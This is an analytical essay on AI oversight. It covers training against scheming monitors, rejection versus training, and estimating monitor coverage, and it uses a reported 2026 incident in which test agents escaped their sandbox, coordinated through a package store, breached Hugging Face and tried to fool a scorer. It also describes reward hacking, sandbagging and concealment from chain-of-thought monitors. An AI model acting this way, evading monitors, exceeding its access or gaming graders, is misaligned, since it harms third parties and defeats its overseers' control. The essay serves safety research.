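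The method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had been deliberately degraded. In models without such damage, it improved predictions of unsafe behaviour, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by probes that read the model's internal activity.

Mutual information is still an indirect measure of what a monitor needs. A chain of thought that states a wrong answer in advance predicts the output perfectly, but it may not show whether the model chose that answer on purpose. The improved prediction of unsafe behaviour is therefore more relevant than the recovered scores. For a model like Astra, the method would also have to work on tasks that the model can complete with hardly any written reasoning.

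## Detectors of scheming: train against them, or reject and retrain

Suppose a monitor reads a model's reasoning and finds the model planning to deceive its developer. This is scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims. The developer can train the model until the monitor stops flagging it, discard it and train a new one, or keep using it under close watch. The choice is hard because a model that has learned to hide its scheming can produce the same clean record after training as one that has stopped.

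Training models against lie detectors and chain-of-thought monitors has led to both honesty and concealment, but those models were lying or cheating for a reward and had no known hidden aims. Researchers' arguments about schemers rely mostly on simple probability models.

### Removing only the schemers that the monitor catches

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a developer who does not know what kind of model a training process will produce. An aligned model does what the developer wants and does not deceive. A detectable schemer schemes in ways that the monitor catches at least some of the time, and an undetectable schemer evades it. (The post calls them weak and strong schemers.)

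In the post's example, the developer has several versions of a model, such as failed release candidates, all trained in roughly the same way. The developer runs each version on situations from deployment, and the monitor catches 60% of them scheming. The other 40% could be aligned or undetectable schemers. If the developer assumes that at most 10% of all versions are undetectable schemers, it can conclude that at least 30% are aligned.

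Now suppose that training against the monitor removes every detectable schemer and has no other effect. The aligned models and the undetectable schemers keep their proportions, so the new share of undetectable schemers is

0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25

Training has made an aligned model much more likely, but it has also made an undetectable schemer two and a half times as likely. To avoid this, training has to favour aligned models over undetectable schemers. The post measures how strongly it does so with a multiplier, R, which is the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training divided by the same ratio before. If A, D and U are the original shares of aligned models, detectable schemers and undetectable schemers, the required value follows in four steps:

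1. After training, only aligned models and undetectable schemers remain.
2. The share of undetectable schemers has not risen if it is at most U. The aligned share must then be at least 1 − U, which equals A + D.
3. The ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers must therefore be at least (A + D)/U. Before training it was A/U.
4. Dividing the new ratio by the old one gives R ≥ (A + D)/A = 1 + D/A.

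In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3, so the ratio has to rise from 3:1 to 9:1.

| Kind of model | Before training | After training, R = 1 | After training, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| Detectable schemer | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Undetectable schemer | 10% | 25% | 10% |

Of every 100 training runs, 60 would have produced a detectable schemer. When R is 1, 45 of those 60 runs produce an aligned model instead, and 15 produce an undetectable schemer. The threshold is strict because it requires, on balance, that all 60 produce aligned models. The post finds little evidence that training against a monitor works that well, and it advises against such training in this example.

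This rule counts only undetectable schemers as a risk, but a detectable schemer in use can also do harm. With R at 1, training replaces each detectable schemer with a random draw from the other two kinds, which is an undetectable schemer one time in four. Training therefore reduces total harm if a detectable schemer would do more than a quarter as much harm as an undetectable one. If both would attempt the same things and the monitor blocks whatever it flags, training is better when the monitor catches less than 75% of a detectable schemer's harmful actions, and leaving the schemer in use is better when it catches more. The developer can also withdraw a schemer once the monitor has caught it, which strengthens the case for leaving the monitor out of training.

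The post gives two other reasons to leave detectable schemers as they are. They can demonstrate the danger to other developers and governments, and they may help researchers estimate how likely future models are to scheme undetected. But a developer may accept an R below the threshold if people are about to hand important decisions to the AI. Even a detectable schemer would then be a disaster, so a higher chance of alignment might justify the extra risk.

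### Why more detections call for more caution

The rule implies that training against a monitor becomes less attractive as the monitor catches more scheming, even though the developer then has more examples of what to remove. In the table, undetectable schemers stay at 10% while the share of detectable ones varies.

| Detectable schemers | Aligned models | Undetectable schemers after training, R = 1 | R needed |
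|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 25% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 9 |

When detectable schemers are common, training has to turn many models into something else, and aligned models are few relative to undetectable schemers. More examples do describe the unwanted behaviour better, according to the post, but they also show in more detail which failures the monitor can detect.

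The percentages are of separately trained models, not of incidents. A thousand incidents from one model are weak evidence about D, and according to the post, it is plausible that training on them would favour alignment. A few incidents from each of many models are more worrying, because some of those models would probably become undetectable schemers under pressure.

Few developers have enough separately trained models to estimate D well. If the monitor catches six out of ten models, the true share could be from about 26% to 88%. With undetectable schemers still at 10%, the required R could range from 1.4 to more than 40.

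### Why the multiplier is hard to estimate

The developer also has to find out what R would be. The post suggests building several monitors whose misses are unrelated, training against some, and evaluating the result with the others.

Suppose a held-out monitor catches 80% of schemers and raises no false alarms. Before training, 70 of every 100 models are schemers, so the monitor flags 56. After training with R at 3, only 10 schemers remain and the monitor flags 8. But it would also flag 8 if R were 1, which would leave 25 schemers, and training had reduced the monitor's coverage from 80% to 32%. The developer can tell these outcomes apart only by knowing whether training against one monitor reduced the held-out monitor's coverage.

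A commenter on the post doubts that anyone can currently build enough unrelated monitors, and concludes that nobody can yet estimate R. The post acknowledges that it has replaced an intuitive judgement about whether to train with one about how well the training will generalise. Even a good result against the held-out monitors would not guarantee the same result in situations the developer did not measure.

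Researchers could instead build schemers on purpose and study how training changes them. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that researchers have sometimes found it very easy to detect or remove misalignment they had deliberately put into a model. Simple probes of internal activity can catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. In some smaller sleeper agents, ordinary further training removed this behavior. Real scheming may also be easy to train away, which would imply a high R, or the artificial kind may be too shallow to resemble it.

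According to a second comment on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a more basic obstacle is that researchers can build and study detectable schemers but, by definition, can't confirm that they have built an undetectable one. The commenter expects the boundary between detectable and undetectable schemers to be blurred in practice, since detection depends on effort and luck, and suggests that researchers work near that boundary and gradually extend what they can detect.

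### Rejecting models instead of training them

A developer can also use the monitor only as a final test. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* compares this with training against the monitor, using the example of a developer who has a list of ideas for producing aligned AI, only 10% of which work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

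If the developer tries the ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the outcome for 100 ideas is:

| | Models | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. The result would probably be much worse if the developer added a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change in its weights to pass. Training would then make that change in all 81 misaligned models that fail, and leave them misaligned. Every model would pass, and only about 10% would be aligned, the same share as without the test. MacDermott presents the 50% as a mathematical result and the 10% as likely, because nobody can be sure what path training will take.

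He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first passer-by translates it with ChatGPT and takes the money, whether or not they speak French.

#### The same filter, judged by two standards

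Rejection raises the share of models that are aligned from 10% to 50%, but it also raises the share that are misaligned and pass the test from 9% to 50%. This is the filter from the three-type model, with R at 1. The commenter who expects a blurred boundary between detectable and undetectable schemers also notes that restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming would act as this filter, provided the attempts are independent. In the earlier example, rejection would also leave 75% aligned models and 25% undetectable schemers.

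MacDermott considers the filter an improvement because he compares it with using an untested model or training against the test. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats the filter as a danger because it compares filtering with leaving a detectable schemer unchanged. The calculations are consistent with each other, and they also show that circumvention is worse than rejection. If training turns all 81 failing models into misaligned models that pass, R is about 0.1.

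#### What a second test adds

A second test of the same quality would raise the aligned share among passing models from 50% to 90%, if its errors were independent of the first test's. On average, 8.1 of the nine aligned models that passed the first test would also pass the second, as would 0.9 of the nine misaligned models. MacDermott notes that a few decent independent detectors could work as well as a single very good one.

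If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 18 models pass again and the aligned share stays at 50%. In a case between these extremes, where the second test still passes 90% of aligned models but also passes half of the misaligned models that got past the first, the aligned share would be 64%. The value of a second test therefore depends on how many of the first test's missed failures it catches, and its overall coverage is a poor measure of that.

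The result also depends heavily on the share of models that are aligned before testing. MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rarer, and the tests worse, than he assumes. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, only 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

### What repeated tries and rejected models change

In MacDermott's example, a model passes the test 18% of the time, so the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses the example of training runs that cost $10 billion each, so finding one model that passes would cost $56 billion on average. With two independent tests, only 9% of models pass both, which raises the average cost to $111 billion, and few organisations would keep discarding models for so long.

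According to the reply, rejecting models early in training would cost less. An early check may also be more reliable than one at the end, because weaker models are less able to fool a test.

#### When the ideas fail together

The 50% figure depends on the assumption that each idea has an independent chance of working. One of MacDermott's commenters expects the ideas to be correlated, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. Another reason, given in the reply, is that the same community, or even the same person, may have thought of all of them. If the ideas are correlated, each failure should lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ones.

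As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, while the test's errors are still independent from one model to the next.

| Models rejected before one passes | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, ideas that all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

A developer who keeps trying in the second case will eventually get a model that passes, even if none of their ideas work. On average, only 10% of these final models are aligned, the same as if the developer had trained against an easily circumvented test. Rejection helps here only if the developer is willing to stop after a few failures and deploy nothing.

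Real ideas probably lie between these two cases. A reply to the commenter points out that some ideas will fail even if alignment is easy, so testing would still help.

#### Learning from the rejected models

The reply to MacDermott argues that a developer with a good test and room for several attempts should use the failures to learn which ideas are bad. Suppose half of the ideas never produce an aligned model and the other half do so 20% of the time, so the average is still 10%. If the developer can identify and drop the bad half, the aligned share among passing models rises from 50% to 69%, and the average number of attempts falls from 5.6 to 3.8.

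But a developer who learns from test results has also started to optimise for passing the test. Suppose one idea on the list reliably produces misaligned models that pass 100% of the time, while another always produces aligned models, which pass only 90% of the time. A developer who keeps the ideas with the highest pass rates will settle on the first. The developer, rather than the model, has then learned to exploit what the test misses. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use validation scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to them, but says that in practice this is far less of a problem than with training.

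#### When training on the test wins

The same reply rejects the idea that a developer should always keep a test out of training. Its argument uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In MacDermott's example, the odds are 9 × 1/9, or even. If training on the test made it worthless, the first factor would fall from 9 to 1. But if the training also raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the odds would be 1 × 1.5, which is better than even. The developer would need only one attempt to get a model, but could no longer use the test to check it.

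Such an increase is plausible if a model acquires lasting values early in training, while it is still too weak to fake them. A simple test could then steer the model towards good values, even if a finished model could easily cheat on it. Training on a badly chosen test could have the opposite effect. The reply's example is a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model makes some mistakes and admits them, while a misaligned one can pass by never admitting any.

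Even if a small change in weights is enough to pass the test, as MacDermott assumes, training may not produce that change. If the rest of the training objective favours failing models by 10 units, an added incentive of 1 unit to pass may have very little effect. The danger is greatest when the rest of the objective favours neither passing nor failing.

### The case against optimising on detectors

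Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the basic objection in 2022. Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The two effects correspond to the two groups that grow in the three-type model.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turns this into a rule. Developers may train on a model's final output, but never on what they learn by examining how the model arrived at it. They rely on that examination to detect misbehavior, and he expects that training on it would quickly destroy their ability to do so where it matters most.

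Mowshowitz applies the rule to indirect pressure too. If a monitor reveals that models are exploiting a bug in a training task and the developer fixes the bug, the exploits that remain are the ones the monitor misses. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that such fixes might exert slight pressure of this kind, though they had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz also thinks developers have strong incentives to break the rule, because training against a monitor makes a model look better in the short term, while much of the long-term harm falls on others. The critical commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* similarly worries that once training has disabled the most obvious measuring device, it becomes much harder to disprove a developer's claim of success.

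John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects even to training on outputs. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he argues that training on human ratings solves some problems but rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice and correct. He would rather understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal into the model directly. That would avoid using detectors as training targets, but nobody yet knows how to do it, and Wentworth puts the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

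### The case for using some detectors

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, agrees with Wentworth that there is no obvious line between outputs and internals, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Internals may even be the best place to specify certain goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because someone is watching.

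Nanda expects such training to work when evading the detector is harder than behaving well, because training usually finds the easiest way to reduce the penalty. If a model can succeed at its task only by evading the detector, the detector must be very robust. In the three-type model, R therefore depends on how easily the trained model can do what the developer wants, as well as on the monitor. The coding experiment at OpenAI partly fits this view. According to Mowshowitz's account, adding the monitor to the reward improved the model at first, and concealment appeared only with further training.

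The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further and tentatively recommends training on some detectors, perhaps many. Its author considers current models mostly helpful and honest, apart from careless work and reward hacking, and credits this to training methods that already rely on imperfect judges. The three-type model supports this reasoning if most models are in fact aligned. With 90% aligned models, 9% detectable schemers and 1% undetectable ones, R has to be only 1.1. Someone who thinks that just 1% of models are aligned and 90% are detectable schemers needs an R of 91. Much of the dispute over training may therefore come from disagreement about how common aligned models are to begin with.

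The essay also recommends a varied set of detectors, so that easy ways to evade one will trigger another. It favours methods that do more than penalise each flagged action. When a monitor finds misbehaviour, a developer can repair the task that encouraged it, leave the example out of training, or have a language model describe the general fault and then teach the model a principle that rules it out. These methods give the model less information about what the monitor can detect. The rule R ≥ 1 + D/A explicitly excludes them, since it assumes that the developer's only choice is whether to train on the incriminating examples. The post favours using the evidence to change the training process first.

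The author is more cautious about scheming itself, and says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. Training seems more reasonable to the author when it is unclear whether the model is scheming.

### Keeping one monitor held out

Bronson Schoen, who commented on Nanda's post, considers a held-out monitor essential. If a developer trains only on behaviour, it can still check the chain of thought to see whether the improvement is real, and if the chain of thought becomes unreliable, the internals may still help. If the developer trains on the internals and the warning signs disappear, it has no deeper evidence to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment, but he thinks they should first show that it doesn't.

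The three-type model shows how much a held-out monitor can contribute. Suppose training against one monitor, with R at 1, leaves 75% aligned models and 25% schemers that this monitor never catches. The developer then discards any model that a second, held-out monitor flags. This second monitor wrongly flags 5% of aligned models.

| Coverage of the schemers that the first monitor misses | Schemers among the models that pass |
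|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.6% |

If the second monitor catches only 5% of schemers, it flags them no more often than it flags aligned models, so it doesn't reduce the risk. If it catches 68%, it brings the share of undetected schemers back to 10%, where it was before training. Above 68%, training against the first monitor and checking with the second leaves less risk than before training. If the developer also trains against the second monitor and the remaining schemers learn to evade it, the share returns to 25%.

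Nanda agreed that a held-out monitor would be useful, but said that the idea covers many cases. Training may break one kind of probe but not another, or the probe for one concept but not for another. He worries less about training against a frozen probe, since the developer can probably build a new one afterwards, than about retraining the probe every 100 steps. Each update closes off one way of evading the probe, and continued training may eventually leave the model with internals that no such probe can read. One commenter suspects that using a probe's score as a reward would do broader damage than training the weights directly against the probe, because tricks learned from rewards might work on more probes. Nanda considers both points open and wants experiments to settle them. He also doubts that tools for reading internals are reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, so developers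 may have less to lose than Schoen assumes.

Training can still affect a monitor that is kept out of the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can also learn to make their reasoning look safe. One reason is that models generalize from the output to the reasoning. The other is that safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both. A held-out monitor can also enter training by accident, as happened at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its plans out of its chain of thought even if nobody had ever trained on that chain of thought.

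The industry has adopted a weaker position than Schoen's. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. *Should you train against the monitor?* says the answer depends on how much of a system's safety comes from monitoring and how much from the model's own alignment. If people have already handed control to AI systems, monitoring contributes nothing, and the author would train against the monitor. If a developer could deploy only one model, the author sees about a 35% chance that the model should have been trained against the monitor, but stresses that this is not a firm opinion.

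### Frequent failures that do little harm

Most of these arguments concern rare failures with severe consequences. A reply to the critical commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* defends training against frequent failures that each do little harm, such as sandbagging. Developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly and have good reason to remove it. For example, a model that sandbags less is more useful for safety research. Training against such failures is close to the low-stakes case, in which a safety property limits only the average rate of harm.

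Training can still teach the model to sandbag in ways that the monitor misses, but the developer does not need to discover this right away. If a held-out check on a sample of tasks shows that the model performs worse than it should, the developer can change the monitor and train again before much harm is done. An undetectable schemer may not allow this correction, because its first visible failure could be catastrophic.

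However, developers often use the same monitor to detect both minor and serious failures. If a developer trains a model to stop mentioning minor sandbagging in its reasoning, the model may also become less likely to mention a serious plan. The limited harm from each minor failure therefore justifies the training only if the developer has another way to detect the serious ones.

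## AI agents in 2026: relying on monitors whose coverage is unknown

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not notice the attack at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, while investigating an alert about something else. The agents had violated a simple safety property, that a model under test must not attack outside systems. A developer needs to know its monitors' coverage to judge how often this might happen again unnoticed, but much of the available evidence comes from failures that were discovered late.

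### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But the agents could all install software from Artifactory, an internal package store, and learned to leave each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it.

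OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | An alert on 27 June about a scan of the internal network |
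| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert on 5 July, after which responders found the administrator-level break-in |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert that led to the discovery on 20 July |

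OpenAI's monitors raised two alerts about such agents before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the scan behind the June alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In July, staff took Artifactory offline and closed some of the holes, then restarted the cyber evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

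A monitor's coverage can be much higher than the coverage of the whole process around it. If a monitor flags 90% of failures but staff stop the agents in only half of those cases, the process stops 45% of failures.

The 19 July alert concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While following up the alert, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

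OpenAI also had a monitor that reads chains of thought, but had concentrated it on internal coding, the traffic behind its 99.9% figure, rather than on research workloads such as these evaluations.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, about evaluations going back to April. The public learned of some failures about three months after they happened, but the disclosure date does not show when Anthropic found out.

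### Why late discoveries give only a minimum

The failures that developers discover late give only a minimum for the number a monitor missed, because other misses may never be found. Suppose a monitor flags 90 failures in a year, and developers later find ten more that it missed. Its coverage is then at most 90%, and it could be far lower.

| Share of missed failures that come to light | Missed failures in all | Coverage |
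|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 20 | 82% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 2% | 500 | 15% |

The incident record is not enough to determine which row applies, and conspicuous failures are more likely to enter it. The July attack had a victim with its own security team, and the agents had earlier caused an outage. An agent that looks up an answer on a public website leaves no victim and breaks nothing, so its failure is easier to miss.

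Recent failures have also had less time to be discovered, so a developer that knows of five missed failures from June and one from September cannot conclude that its monitoring improved.

Reaction times have a similar bias. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a great improvement on July. But only failures that the monitor catches have an alert time, so the average alert time doesn't measure how many failures it misses.

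The number of failures a monitor catches is only a minimum. A developer can estimate the true number by planting known failures, auditing a random sample of what the monitor passed, comparing two monitors, or reviewing old logs with a better monitor. All four methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Planting known failures

If a developer plants 100 failures and the monitor flags 90, the estimated coverage is 90%. This estimate assumes that the planted failures are as easy to catch as real ones. When Claude Mythos Preview rewrote reward hacks that Anthropic's reinforcement learning monitor had reliably caught, about 40% of them no longer raised a severe alert. If rewriting worked equally well on everything the developer's monitor had caught, the same monitor's coverage would fall from 90% to 54%.

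Persistence has a similar effect on programming tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. An automated attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt per task, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. A developer who plants only first attempts will overestimate how well the tests catch wrong repairs from an agent that keeps trying.

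OpenAI has used past incidents as planted failures to test its monitoring. It replayed the logs of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The interval suggests that OpenAI counted from an escape on the night of 9 July, but in its own timeline agents reached the internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. An alert on the night of 9 July would still have left enough time to stop the attack.

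The replay, however, is a very weak measurement of coverage. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the result is poor evidence that the monitor would catch attacks OpenAI had not studied. The replay also tests only one incident, which a monitor with 5% coverage would have a 1 in 20 chance of catching. Even a fair test of this size could therefore rule out only coverage below 5%. The 700 agents involved do not count as 700 tests, because they shared methods and instructions on the same message board.

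OpenAI ran another replay after pausing a model built for long tasks. The model reran a small set of cases from internal use in which it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. The outcome was minor, but agents had also probed their surroundings for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, so a developer may want to count such attempts separately from harmless slips.

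Models can also create the failures themselves. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. These exercises test containment, but each attempt is also a failure that a monitor ought to flag. The attempts should be more realistic than anything engineers would write by hand, since the models work out the methods. They still differ from spontaneous failures because the models are following an instruction. The lie detector in the 2026 follow-up study caught instructed lies far more often than spontaneous ones. An agent that drifts into an attack while trying to finish its task may likewise describe its actions quite differently from one told to attack.

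### Auditing what the monitor passed

A random sample of unflagged cases contains real failures in their real proportions, so the developer does not have to guess what missed failures look like. But the auditor has to recognise them, and the sample has to be large because they are rare.

The agent from the opening section performs a million actions a day, and its monitor flags 95 genuine failures among them. If auditors read 3,000 random unflagged actions and find no failures, the 3/n rule implies that the rate of missed failures could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 a day. Coverage could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%. To show that the monitor misses no more than five failures a day, which would put coverage at 95%, the auditors would have to read 600,000 unflagged actions without finding a failure. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, they would have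 to read 1.2 million.

A developer can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. An auditor who had known this in June could have found the board by reading a few records from unsolved tasks. To get an estimate for all the tasks, the auditor must also sample the rest and weight each group's results by its size.

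To check how complete its data were, METR randomly picked 100 messages from the main board and searched its transcripts (the records of each agent's reasoning and actions) for the step in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. These estimates have a margin of error. If 92 of the 100 messages could be traced, for example, the true share would probably be between 85% and 96%. The sample also came from one board, so it could not include messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. METR found some of those by other means and believes that they were a small minority.

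### Comparing two monitors

Two monitors that review the same cases can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

Suppose monitor A catches 80 failures and monitor B catches 60, with 48 of them caught by both. A has caught 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If A does equally well on the failures that B missed, then A's 80 catches are 80% of all failures:

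total failures ≈ (A's catches × B's catches) ÷ catches in common = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the monitors caught 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different failures, which leaves 8 that neither caught. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 92 to about 108 through sampling error alone.

If there are also 50 failures of a kind that neither monitor can detect, A still catches 80, B still catches 60 and they still share 48, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 150, and both monitors miss 58 failures instead of 8. A's real coverage is 53%, not the 80% estimated from the comparison. More data would not correct the error, because the undetectable failures do not affect any number in the formula.

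The monitors must also work separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's current system as a sequence. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. If the investigators receive only what the classifiers pass on, the classifiers will already have caught every failure the investigators confirm, so the formula will always give zero unseen failures. To get a useful comparison, OpenAI would have to send the investigators a random share of the traffic the classifiers had cleared. A sequence also loses coverage at each stage, so three stages that each catch 95% of the failures they receive catch 86% overall.

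The two lists of cases must also cover the same kind of event. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts selected by signs of intrusion, and later 1,196 more broadly selected ones that mentioned the main message board. The combined collection had about 1,300 transcripts, so around 180 were on both lists. The formula would put the total at about 1,900, which implies that 600 relevant transcripts were missing. METR's random sample of messages suggests that far fewer were missing. The estimate was probably too high because the searches had different targets. About 100 transcripts with signs of intrusion did not match the search for the board, so the lists overlapped less than they would have if both searches had covered the same population.

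#### Monitors that make the same mistakes

With AI monitors, the usual problem is too much overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models often made mistakes on the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

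effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, because combining votes cannot add information that the judges don't have.

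*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar pattern in ten open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download). Their average error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining the same monitor from another seed therefore provides a less independent check than using a different model.

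These correlations give an idea of how shared errors could affect the comparison of A and B, although they don't come from the monitoring of agents and they include both misses and false alarms. The table assumes 100 real failures, of which A catches 80 and B catches 60. Only the correlation between their misses varies.

| Correlation between misses | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
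|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.206 | 52 | 92 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.391 | 56 | 86 | 2 | 16 |

As the correlation between the monitors' misses rises, the estimate of unseen failures falls while the actual number grows. A developer who sees two monitors agree more closely might conclude that they miss few failures, when they may just miss the same ones. The estimate is still useful as a minimum unless the monitors' misses are negatively correlated, as they probably were in the two searches for METR's transcripts.

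Hugging Face's security team was a better second monitor for OpenAI than another language model would have been, because it worked from different records and nothing the agents wrote in OpenAI's sandbox could affect what it saw. But it could detect only attacks on Hugging Face.

### Reviewing old logs with a better monitor

A developer that has kept its logs can search them again once it knows what to look for. If the old monitor caught 60 failures and a new one finds 40 more in the same logs, the old monitor's coverage was at most 60%. If those 40 are only half of what the old monitor missed, it missed 80 and its coverage was about 43%. To calculate the actual coverage, the developer must know what fraction of the old monitor's misses the new one finds.

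After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from past training and evaluation runs, including the models' chains of thought. It says hindsight improved its coverage of the behaviour involved. The review showed that agents had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe their surroundings during the training runs that led to the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent got into the environment that contained the library, copied the code into its answer and received a reward.

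The grader had missed these failures, and training reinforced them. Some agents had learned in training to communicate through improvised channels, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board in Artifactory more obvious to them. The agents that set up the July board had trained in a period when an earlier board was in use. The habits strengthened by these misses carried over to an evaluation in which the agents found a way out. Before that, a developer might have classed the misses as low-stakes, because an agent that cheats in a sealed training environment does little immediate harm.

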